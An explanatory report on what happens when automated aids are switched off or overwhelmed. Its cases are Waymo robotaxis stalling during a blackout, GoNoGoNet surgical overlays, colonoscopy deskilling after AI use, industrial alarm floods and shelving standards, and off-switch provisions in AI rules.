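As a made-up example of how the delay grows, suppose 40 remote staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 80 a minute. If 120 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After half an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and a new request waits 15 minutes for an answer. If requests then fall to 40 a minute, the staff need another half-hour to clear the queue.

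This staffing would look generous on an ordinary day. In a fleet of 3,000 cars that each send one request every 75 minutes on average, staff would receive about 40 requests a minute. If the requests were unrelated, the total would rarely exceed 60 a minute, and 80 would be extremely unlikely. But a blackout can make many cars need help at once for the same reason. If every car sent requests three times as often, staff would receive about 120 a minute until the power returned or the cars left the road. Process plants have the same problem when one fault sets off many alarms.

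Small changes near the limit have a large effect:

| Change made before the surge | Requests a minute | Answers a minute | Wait after half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 80 | 15 minutes |
| 10 more staff | 120 | 100 | 6 minutes |
| 20 more staff | 120 | 120 | Almost none |
| A quarter fewer requests | 90 | 80 | About 4 minutes |
| A third fewer requests | 80 | 80 | Almost none |

This simplified example overstates the growth of the queue because a waiting car doesn't usually send a second request. But it also leaves out the extra requests that come in when a stationary car blocks others.

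The order in which staff answer requests also matters, as it did for the operator who couldn't check every alarm in a shift. A car blocking a fire engine should come before one waiting at a quiet corner. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays much longer than a shortage of staff would. He points out that some robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. Smith was speculating, without access to Waymo's data.

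The published figures give his suggestion some support. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help the whole fleet. Even if all 7,000 crossings had produced requests within two hours, 70 people could have kept up by answering each one in about 70 seconds. Since only some crossings produced a request, the backlog suggests that answers took much longer, that requests came in very short bursts, or that many of the staff weren't available, perhaps because they were helping cars in other cities.

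CBS News also says that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. In its filing, Waymo instead blames the number of requests. A lost connection could have contributed in some places, and it would have been a worse problem, because extra staff could not have reached the cars to help them.

### More staff or fewer requests

Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would help with any surge, including an unforeseen one. But they would have little to do on most days, and a company can't train new people in the first half-hour of a blackout. Staff on call, or people moved from other work, would be cheaper if they could start quickly enough.

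Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which lets the cars cross at dead traffic lights with fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dead lights also triggers an internal alert, so the company can respond sooner.

The blackout marking is similar to raising an alarm threshold. One dark signal on a normal evening is unusual and may justify a check, but when every signal in a district is dark, staff learn almost nothing new from the hundredth request. However, a person no longer checks some crossings where the software could be wrong. Waymo hasn't said how many requests the change eliminates or how often staff used to correct the car at a dark signal. If they almost never did, the confirmations were mostly nuisance alerts and Waymo loses little by dropping them, but if corrections were common, the update reduces delays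 but raises the risk of collisions.

The change also deals only with blackouts. An earthquake could damage roads, bring down the mobile network and send fire engines all over the city at once, giving the cars new reasons to ask for help. For such cases, a car needs a safe action that doesn't depend on an answer, such as pulling over after a short wait. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, shouldn't count as fully able to handle its own failures.

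### What regulators did in 2026

California's two regulators of driverless cars, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission, said they were looking into the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative acknowledged at a commission conference in January 2026 that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". In February the city asked the commission to require emergency plans that match the size of a company's fleet and joint exercises to test them. It also wanted access to data on where cars stop and for how long. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

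Neither regulator appears to have published findings on the blackout. A letter from the commission, signed by Huneycutt (2026), shows that its staff asked Waymo for more information and that in May the company supplied procedures for keeping riders safe during operational disruptions. Most of the city's complaints, however, were about the people the cars were blocking.

The Department of Motor Vehicles did restrict Waymo in November 2026, but for a different reason. It barred the company's cars from California freeways after some had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating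 areas. The cars kept running on ordinary streets, where the stoppages of the previous December had occurred.

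## Surgery and endoscopy: AI guidance on the screen and after it is removed

Switching off AI guidance on a surgeon's screen may remove a warning that would have prevented an injury, though it doesn't create an obstruction the way stopping a robotaxi can. Doctors who have worked with AI for months may also search less carefully without it, and a Polish colonoscopy study suggests this can happen quite quickly.

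### Green and red zones on the video

Surgeons usually remove a gallbladder through small cuts while watching video from a camera inside the abdomen. They have to cut the duct that leads out of the gallbladder without damaging the main bile duct it joins. Many bile duct injuries happen because the surgeon misreads the picture.

GoNoGoNet is an AI model meant to prevent such mistakes. It colours areas that are safe to dissect green ("Go") and dangerous areas red ("No-Go"). It gives no guidance for areas it leaves uncoloured.

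In *Evaluating the Future Role of Surgical AI in the Operating Room*, Alseidi describes how he and his colleagues trained the model. Expert surgeons marked the zones on images of operations, and the model learned to reproduce their markings. The team tested it with tenfold cross-validation. They divided the material into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test. This shows how the model performs on new images from the same collection, but images from other hospitals may look different.

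Laplante, Namazi and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of an artificial intelligence platform*, tested the model against an outside panel of six experienced surgeons, who drew both zones by hand on 47 still frames. The frames came from 25 operations performed by nine surgeons in three countries. The researchers combined the drawings into a consensus and compared it with the model's colours pixel by pixel.

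| Average over the frames | Go (green) | No-Go (red) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the experts' zone that the AI coloured | 52% | 80% |
| Share of the AI's coloured area inside the experts' zone | 70% | 84% |
| Share of pixels classified correctly | 92% | 92% |
| Dice score | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The Dice score measures how well two areas overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (AI's area + experts' area)

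Suppose the experts' safe zone covers 100 small squares, and GoNoGoNet colours 52 of them and about 22 squares outside the zone. The score is then 2 × 52 / (74 + 100), or about 0.60, which is close to the reported average.

The 92% accuracy for green is weak evidence that the model can identify the safe zone. The published figures imply that this zone fills only about a tenth of the picture, so a model that never coloured anything green would be roughly 90% accurate.

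GoNoGoNet was clearly better at finding danger zones than safe ones. *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer* (Cheang, Han and Jie, 2026) reports the same pattern for a rectal surgery model, which had Dice scores of about 0.90 for two danger zones but 0.685 for the safe plane. Part of the gap may come from the shape of the zones, since a small error at the edge of a thin strip affects a large share of its area.

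The experts' markings aren't a perfect standard either. *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support* (2026), a review of 113 studies, notes that expert surgeons don't always agree well with each other, even within one study.

### Why a wrong green is worse than a wrong red

If the AI colours a danger zone green, the surgeon may cut the bile duct. Colouring a safe zone red does much less damage each time. The surgeon loses time checking the area or working around it, and repeated false warnings can lead surgeons to ignore correct ones.

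A short calculation shows how sure the AI should be before it colours an area green. Let p be the probability that the area is safe, H the harm of cutting there if it is dangerous, and T the cost of avoiding it if it is safe. Cutting there is worthwhile only if the expected harm is smaller than the expected saving:

(1 − p) × H < p × T, which means p > H / (H + T)

If an injury is 100 times as bad as a detour, the area must be more than 99% likely to be safe. By the same reasoning, a risk of just over 1% would justify colouring an area red, but a model that followed this rule could turn most of the picture red. Leaving uncertain areas uncoloured avoids the problem, provided surgeons don't treat a lack of colour as permission to cut.

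GoNoGoNet's green is probably well short of 99% reliable, since 30% of it lay outside the experts' safe zone. This doesn't mean a 30% risk of injury, because some of that area may have been harmless tissue that the experts left unmarked. The AI also failed to colour 20% of the danger zone red. The measures don't show how much of that 20% was green rather than uncoloured, which matters a great deal because green marks tissue as safe.

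### Where the injuries happened

In *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023) ran GoNoGoNet on recordings of 11 operations in which the surgeon injured a bile duct, and compared them with 11 operations on inflamed gallbladders that experts considered safe. The share of contacts between instruments and tissue that fell outside the green zone was 33.6 percentage points higher in the operations with injuries.

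Of the 11 actions that caused the injuries, 4 were in a red area, 5 in an area without colour and 2 in a green area. The model's threshold for green was already at its maximum, so a stricter setting would not have removed these two errors.

A surgeon who only avoided red would have had a warning before 4 of the 11 injuries, compared with 9 for a surgeon who stayed inside the green. In the other two cases, the display would have made the harmful action look safe. The validation also suggests that GoNoGoNet leaves about half of the safe zone without green, so surgeons who always stopped at the edge of the green would often stop for harmless tissue.

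With only 11 injuries, the true share in red areas could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. The surgeons also didn't see the colours while operating. If they had, some might have stopped at a red area, but others might have trusted their own reading of the anatomy, especially if they had often seen red over safe tissue.

### Use in the operating room

Hameed, Laplante and colleagues (2023), in *What is the educational value and clinical utility of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 20 surgeons and trainees who had tried GoNoGoNet, 10 of them during operations. Seven of those 10 thought it gave effective real-time feedback, but only four thought it improved decisions and performance. Three said it disrupted their work, and two noticed a significant time lag.

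Lag can put the colours over the wrong tissue. Other systems in live tests had delays of 33 to 210 milliseconds, according to *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support*. If the picture shifts at two centimetres a second, a 210-millisecond delay puts the colours about four millimetres out of place, a large error next to a narrow duct.

Everyone in the survey wanted to be able to turn the system on and off at will. This makes sense for a display that can get in the way, but the Alaskan terrain warnings show how easily people forget to turn an aid back on when conditions get worse.

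A trial in Toronto, registered as NCT07186803, gives surgeons that choice. Syfrah (2025), a website that summarises trial records, lists a target of 70 participants at two hospitals. The researchers randomly assign surgeons to operate with or without AI, and those with AI can ask for it to be turned off at any point. The main outcome is whether the surgeon achieves the "critical view of safety", which requires clearing fat and fibrous tissue from around the duct and artery, freeing the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and seeing only two structures entering the gallbladder. Experts judge this from video without knowing the surgeon's group.

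The trial was still recruiting in January 2026 and planned to finish collecting data in July. It is much too small to measure injuries directly. Even if one operation in 200 led to a bile duct injury, 70 operations would probably include none. The AI group also has a second model, which generates written comments on the three criteria, so any benefit could come from those comments instead of the coloured zones.

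In another randomised trial, Kitaguchi, Kosugi and colleagues (2025) tested AI navigation at three Japanese centres (*A multicentre randomized controlled trial exploring the clinical usefulness*). This appears to be the trial planned in *Exploring the impact of an artificial intelligence-based intraoperative image navigation system*, since the types of centre match. In that protocol, patients who need part of the left side of the bowel removed are randomly assigned to surgery with or without the AI. The main outcome is how long the surgeon takes to recognise structures such as the ureter and nerves after they appear on the screen.

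There is some reason to expect the AI to help with this. A model described by Cheang and colleagues recognised structures before the surgeon did in 75% of cases. The figure was 84% for surgeons without a Japanese qualification in endoscopic surgery and 66% for surgeons with it. But faster recognition is only useful if it changes what the surgeon does. The protocol counts injuries as a secondary outcome, but they may be too rare for this kind of trial to show a difference.

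Most other evidence from live use comes from small studies. The review of 113 studies found only 13 that ran an AI during real operations, with between 1 and 51 procedures each. Five of the 13 hid the AI's output from the surgeon, which is a safe way to measure accuracy but can't show whether surgeons make better decisions with the AI.

Even so, some products are already in use. Cheang and colleagues describe the navigation models they reviewed as prototypes without regulatory approval, but Japan approved one system, EUREKAα, in April 2024, according to *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence is useful* (Mita, Mineta and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares 54 hernia repairs that used the system with 454 that didn't. Its records go back to February 2020, so many of the operations without AI probably took place years before those with it, and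 other changes at the hospital could explain any difference between the two groups.

### What to show when blood covers the lens

Cheang and colleagues note that bleeding, smoke and handling of the tissue make small structures especially hard for AI to recognise. Suppose a surgeon could cut next in any of 100 small areas, 40 of them dangerous and 60 safe. The AI does about as well as in the validation study while the view is clear, but then some blood gets on the lens.

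| Colour on the screen | Clear view: dangerous | Clear view: safe | Blood: dangerous | Blood: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 32 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| None | 7 | 23 | 18 | 30 |
| Green | 1 | 31 | 6 | 20 |

When the view is clear, green on the full map is very useful because only 1 in 32 green areas is dangerous. When there is blood on the lens, 6 in 26 green areas are dangerous. The screen still shows plenty of green, so a surgeon who has learned to trust it has no obvious reason to stop. The graded alarms in the Berlin plant have the same weakness when their levels no longer mean what they did.

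A display that shows only danger zones never marks a dangerous area as safe. It keeps the 16 correct warnings but leaves 24 dangerous areas unmarked, up from 8. If surgeons assume that anything not red is safe, removing the green achieves very little, and it doesn't make the red more accurate either. Airbus's backup speed scale can replace a failed reading because its coloured bands come from a different sensor, whereas GoNoGoNet's red and green come from the same camera picture.

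Hiding all the colours removes the wrong advice, but also the 16 correct warnings. When the problem is blood on the lens, this loss is small because the surgeon can clean the lens and switch the colours back on.

A notice that the AI can't assess the view has the same advantage, and the surgeon also learns from it why the colours have gone. The colours can return automatically once the picture is clear, so nobody has to remember to switch them back on. However, the system must detect when the picture is bad, which should be fairly easy when blood covers the lens, because the whole image changes at once. Inflammation varies by degrees, so a detector will sometimes miss it or show the notice when the view is good enough.

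Heavy inflammation is a harder case because cleaning the lens doesn't help and the problem can last the whole operation. Hiding everything would leave the surgeon without the AI during an operation where a warning could be especially valuable. If the red zones are still reasonably accurate in inflamed tissue, it would probably be better to keep them and add a notice that unmarked areas may be dangerous. If they aren't, the AI should be off, and the surgeon should rely on other methods, such as asking a colleague or taking an X-ray of the ducts.

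The evidence for these choices is uneven. Operating without a display is ordinary surgery, so its results are well known. The evidence for GoNoGoNet's full map comes from recorded operations and the opinions of a few users. The evidence for showing only danger zones is indirect: the AI matched experts better on those zones, but the red areas marking them covered only 4 of the 11 actions that caused injuries. The case for a notice is mainly reasoning like the example here. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a design between the full map and danger zones only. It highlights an alert zone, defined by fixed landmarks, and the surface of the gallbladder, which the surgeon should stay close to.

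Researchers could compare the displays on recorded operations without putting patients at risk. In Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026), *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, 150 surgeons watched recordings with or without AI markings. The recordings included three operations with real injuries. A similar study could assign a different display to each of four groups and include recordings with blood, smoke and inflammation.

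### Colonoscopy without AI after AI

Doctors who get used to an AI and then lose it may perform worse than they did before they had it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested this at four Polish centres. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers.

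The centres introduced the AI in November and December 2021 as part of a trial, and it then switched on or off automatically depending on the day. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

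The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. That is somewhat reassuring, but these adenomas were so few that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

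### Other explanations for the fall

Between the two periods, the patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, but the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds ratio for exposure to AI was 0.69. Applying that ratio to the original detection rate of 28.4% gives about 21.5%, so the changes in age and sex don't seem to explain the fall.

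Workload is a more serious alternative explanation. The analysis includes 795 examinations from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from after, 734 with AI and 648 without. The two periods were about equally long, and the second count leaves out up to 400 examinations from the first weeks. Unless a much larger share of patients met the study's criteria in the second period, the doctors were much busier, and hurried doctors may miss more adenomas whether or not AI has any effect. Comparing how long they spent inspecting the bowel in each period would help separate the two explanations. Data from similar centres that never introduced AI would help too, since the second period also fell in winter.

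Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months of part-time AI use seems unlikely to have erased much of their ability. They may have become less attentive on AI-free days because they were used to waiting for a marker. Levartovsky and Kopylov raise a similar concern in a letter to the journal, citing an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on. If attention is the problem, it might recover fairly quickly once a hospital removes the AI for good and doctors know that no marker will come. The Polish study can't show whether this happens, because its doctors kept returning to AI use.

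van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter under the same title as the study, suggest that doctors using AI practise detection less and put more effort into other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their own study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

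Omer Ahmad, an outside expert quoted by Scimex, is less cautious and calls the result the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. But a single before-and-after comparison with this much extra work in the second period is fairly weak evidence that AI was the cause, although the result fits the pooled laboratory experiments in which people did worse after automation failed.

### When the AI is available only part of the time

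If the effect is real, using AI for only some examinations could leave patients worse off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Adding this to the 22.4% that the Polish doctors achieved without AI after its introduction gives 30.5% on days with AI, only 2.1 points above their rate before they had it.

With AI available for a share x of examinations, the average detection rate would be 22.4% + 8.1x percentage points. It would return to the original 28.4% when x is about 74%. If AI were available less often than that, because of faults, cost or a shortage of equipment, the centre would find fewer adenomas than if it had never introduced AI. This estimate is very rough, because it combines results from different hospitals and the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is uncertain. If the fall were 1.6 points, AI would need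 to be available for only about 20% of examinations to make up for it. If it were 10.5 points, even constant use of AI wouldn't be enough.

If doctors in the comparison groups of colonoscopy trials also used AI on other patients, their unaided results may have been worse than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues point out in their reply that the trials would then exaggerate the benefit of AI. Some of that benefit may also matter less to patients, since Cheang and colleagues describe an American study in which most of the extra polyps found with AI were tiny or of a type with little clinical significance.

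Both letters recommend regular practice with the AI off, but practice alone may not be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period and still found fewer adenomas. Van de Sande and colleagues also suggest measuring performance with and without AI separately. This would show a hospital how well its doctors work unaided, which it needs to know before it switches the AI off.

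## Rules for taking alarms and AI systems out of service

Process plants, such as refineries and nuclear power stations, have more detailed rules for silencing one alarm than the main AI rules have for switching off a whole system. A control-room operator may have to record why an alarm is off and for how long, and the alarm can switch back on automatically if no one restores it. Accidents in which operators had more alarms than they could handle were one reason for these rules.

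### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms arriving faster than operators can deal with them. On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and the disturbance interrupted the flow through several connected columns. *When Good Alarms Go Bad* (2015), a paper by the safety consultancy exida, explains that the operators restored the flow, but the outlet valve of one column stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. The column filled and overflowed through a relief valve into the flare knock-out drum, a vessel that catches liquid before waste gas reaches the flare. The drum overfilled too, a pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

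An alarm had warned of the high level in the drum, but the two operators didn't respond to it. They received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. If they had shared these equally, each would have had about five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and act. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), a guideline for offshore platforms, predicts that operators will abandon an alarm system that produces more than 10 alarms a minute, and the one at Milford Haven produced 25. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), an overview by a company that sells control systems, reports that the operators abandoned the system as "being more of a hindrance than a help".

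The alarms were one of several causes. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator, also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had a better chance of noticing the drum, but they would still have had to discover that the valve was shut.

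Switching off every alarm during the flood would probably have made little difference, because the operators had already stopped using them. Showing only the most important ones would have been more useful. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate recommends that only about 5% of the alarms that occur should have high priority. At Milford Haven that would have been about 14 alarms, or one every 48 seconds, close to the one a minute that the guideline gives as manageable in a major upset. The Directorate also recommends giving the most important alarms a fixed place on a display that is always visible. One of its examples is a high level in the flare knock-out drum, the alarm that the Milford Haven operators missed.

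### Muting every alarm at once

During the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, more than 100 alarms came on in the first few minutes, and the operators found the constant buzzing and flashing distracting. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, one button stopped all the sounds and all the flashing lights together. Operators who pressed it for quiet also lost the signals that drew attention to important alarms.

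Some designers have proposed a "silent control room" function, which mutes or reduces all alarms for a limited time during a severe upset. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate advises against it because it lets a plant keep an unusable alarm system without fixing the cause. If a plant installs one anyway, the Directorate's guideline requires strict procedures against misuse, and safety-critical alarms must always sound.

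The day and night drillers at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma both went further and switched off their entire alarm system before a blowout and fire in 2018, according to *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a report by the oil and gas producers' association IOGP. The system made little distinction between drilling and other phases of the work, and it would have produced numerous non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout.

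It isn't clear that the switched-off alarms would have helped. IOGP says the drillers overlooked vital signs of gas entering the well because the system was off. But it also quotes the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the accident. The board concluded that most of the alarms would have been unrelated to the developing blowout and that the system wouldn't have alerted the driller effectively. If the board is right, switching off the alarms did little harm by itself. The larger failure was that nothing replaced them. The crew also neglected most of the required flow checks, in which workers test whether a well is flowing, and those checks could have revealed the gas without an alarm.

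### Three ways to silence one alarm

Two closely related standards let plants silence alarms individually. ISA-18.2 is American. Its international counterpart is IEC 62682, published as IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). Both distinguish three kinds of suppression:

- Shelving is a temporary measure by the operator, usually against a nuisance alarm.
- Suppression by design follows a rule that engineers wrote in advance, and hides alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state.
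- Removal from service is for an alarm that needs repair, replacement or testing.

In all three cases the system keeps processing the alarm in the background. The OPC Foundation's *4.8 Alarms*, a specification for industrial software, contrasts this with a disabled alarm, which the system doesn't process at all. Plant staff can therefore check afterwards how often a silenced alarm would have sounded, provided its sensor still works.

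The table combines the requirements of the standards, as Siemens and exida describe them, with the Norwegian guideline's rules on authorisation and records.

| | Shelving | Suppression by design | Removal from service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | The operator, with special authorisation for critical alarms | Engineers, when they write the rule | Whoever issues the permit |
| When it ends | After a preset time | When the plant's state changes | When someone returns the alarm to service |
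| What the plant records | Who did it, why and for how long | The rule and the alarms it hid | The reason and any interim alarms |
| Protection in the meantime | A list of shelved alarms, but usually no substitute | The alarm that shows the underlying cause | Interim alarms |

A shelved alarm returns automatically when its timer runs out, a feature that the inhibit switches in Alaskan aircraft lacked. Shelving is also easy to trace. In one control system, WinCC OA, users need permission to silence anything, and a log stores their names, according to the manual *Alarm shelving and suppression*. However, shelving doesn't repair the alarm, and an operator can shelve it again each time it returns. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate calls shelving a "last resort" and suggests looking for alarms that operators shelve often, since these probably need fixing.

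The current standards require control systems to offer shelving, but many plants hesitate to let their operators use it, according to exida's *Alarm Shelving Relieve the Symptoms of Nuisance Alarms*. They have reason to be cautious, because an operator under pressure may shelve an alarm that matters. But operators who can't shelve a nuisance alarm will probably ignore it, which leaves no record and has no time limit.

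Better settings can remove much of the need for shelving. Siemens cites a study in which short delays before an alarm sounds or clears, together with other changes to the settings, reduced the number of alarms by 45–90%. With these changes, a pressure that hovers around its limit causes one alarm or none, instead of dozens.

The main remedy for alarm floods is suppression by design, in which rules hide alarms automatically so that operators don't have to do it during an emergency. When a pump stops, for example, the flow drops, and a rule can hide the low-flow alarm because the operator already knows about the pump. ISA's *Applying alarm management* recommends such rules for planned changes, such as a start-up, and for sudden ones, such as a compressor failure.

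A rule that suppresses alarms can act on false information, so the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate forbids suppression that depends on an unreliable signal. This is sensible, but it works only if the system can detect that the signal is wrong. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a closed valve as open and couldn't detect the error, so any suppression rule that relied on that valve's position could have hidden the wrong alarms.

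Removal from service is the most demanding of the three. exida describes it as an administrative process with a permit system, and Siemens says the plant has to document why it removed the alarm and which interim alarms replace it. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people, shows why substitutes matter. Staff started up a unit although colleagues had reported faults in a tower's level indicator, its sight glass (a window for checking the level by eye) and a pressure control valve. The tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. A permit that required a plan for measuring the level in the meantime might have delayed the start-up.

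A substitute can also fail. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, also in 2005, a tank's level gauge failed, so its alarm did not sound. An independent safety switch should have warned the operator and stopped the flow into the tank, but it did neither. Someone therefore has to test any substitute named on a permit before the plant relies on it.

### Nuclear crews with half or a quarter of the alarms

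Rules that hide most alarms could also hide something the operators need. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission commissioned an experiment on this, which researchers ran in a full-scale simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Six crews took part, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator who worked at the power station that the simulator copied. The researchers varied three features of the alarm system:

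- The first was the number of alarms. Crews saw all of them, about half of them (without the nuisance alarms) or about a quarter (without redundant alarms either).
- The second was the treatment of the less important alarms. The system either hid them until an operator asked for them or moved them to a separate screen for low-priority alarms.
- The third was the display. Alarms appeared as tiles in fixed positions, as a mixture of tiles and a list of messages, or as part of the diagrams of the plant.

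The researchers combined these features into eight versions. Each crew used every version twice, once in a simple scenario and once in a complex one, for a total of 96 trials. The researchers measured the state of the plant and the operators' task performance, understanding of the situation and workload.

The alarm system made surprisingly little difference to any of these. Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, and its few effects mostly depended on how complex the scenario was. The researchers considered but rejected the explanation that a poorly designed test had hidden the differences. They thought all eight versions were fairly good, and that the operators had plenty of other information and changed how they gathered it to suit each version.

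The operators wanted the largest reduction in alarms, and in 16 scenarios they didn't identify any important information that it had removed. They preferred hiding low-priority alarms to showing them on a separate screen, which rarely held anything useful and could distract them or lead them to read the wrong list. But they didn't want the system to delete the hidden alarms, which they used to confirm what had happened. They also stopped using long message lists when there were many alarms, and found tiles in fixed positions easier to use.

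The experiment is good evidence that a well-designed system can hide three quarters of its alarms without obvious harm. It is weaker evidence that hiding them helps, since six crews are too few to reveal a small benefit and all of them coped even with the full set of alarms. The researchers also avoided deliberately poor designs, so the results don't show what happens when a suppression rule is faulty. No crew worked with the alarms switched off.

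A reduction of this size wouldn't have been enough at Milford Haven. Removing three quarters of the 275 alarms would have left about 69 in 11 minutes, or six a minute, a rate that the Norwegian guideline describes as hard to cope with. The operators would also have needed alarm priorities or a fixed display for key alarms.

### What AI rules require

The alarm standards cover how to protect the plant while an alarm is off. The main rules on AI mostly cover the power to switch a system off and are much vaguer about how people should do the work afterwards.

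The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medical devices and critical infrastructure. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people supervising such a system be able to ignore its output, decide not to use it, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state. A robotaxi could reach one by parking at the side of the road, but whether a decision aid can be stopped safely depends on what its users can do without it.

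Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, says developers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so such plans are optional. Under Article 26, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. This goes further than providing an off-switch, because it can oblige the organisation to use one, but the article doesn't say how staff should manage during the suspension.

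These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as supplying gas and electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. NIST recommends that organisations have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" that don't perform as intended. Organisations should also consider workable alternatives that don't use AI, plan for recovery after incidents, and prepare for failures in high-risk systems bought from other companies. These recommendations come closest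 to a plan for the work after a system is switched off, but they set no time limits or staffing levels.

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One of them, "governable", calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It also calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences, which is important because people can be slow to notice that a system is getting worse. The principle doesn't cover what should replace a deactivated system.

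| | Power to switch off | Plan for the work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required for high-risk systems | Optional |
| NIST framework | Recommended | Recommended in general terms |
| Defense Department principle | Required | Not mentioned |

None of these provisions requires the information that a refinery must record when it removes a single alarm from service. If a hospital paused its sepsis alerts, as Michigan did, a comparable record would include the reason, who approved the pause, how nurses should look for sepsis in the meantime, and what has to happen before the alerts return.

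### Why the plan matters

Being able to switch off an AI filter doesn't settle how alarms will be handled without it. In a hypothetical control room, a gas network produces 90 alarms an hour, and an AI filter passes 12 of them to a single operator. The Norwegian guideline gives average alarm rates that one operator can handle in normal operation, which are used here as a rough scale.

| Arrangement | One alarm per operator every | Rating |
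|---|---|---|
| AI filter on, one operator | 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Filter off, one operator | 40 seconds | Very likely unacceptable |
| Filter off, two operators | 80 seconds | Worse than "likely to be over-demanding" |
| Filter off, fixed rules remove 75%, one operator | 2 minutes 40 seconds | Between over-demanding and manageable |
| Filter off, fixed rules remove 75%, two operators | 5 minutes 20 seconds | Manageable |

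The off-switch works in every row where the filter is off, so all of those arrangements would pass a test of the switch alone. Only the last one keeps the operators' workload as light as before, and it needs a second person and up-to-date suppression rules. The 75% figure comes from simulated disturbances in a nuclear plant, so the figure for a real gas network would have to be measured separately.

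### The case for a simple off-switch

One argument for requiring only an off-switch is that an inspector can test it in a minute. Partial modes are much harder to test, because an aid with six functions that staff can switch on and off separately has 64 possible settings, and a fault may appear in only one of them. The fully off state is only one setting, and software updates don't change it.

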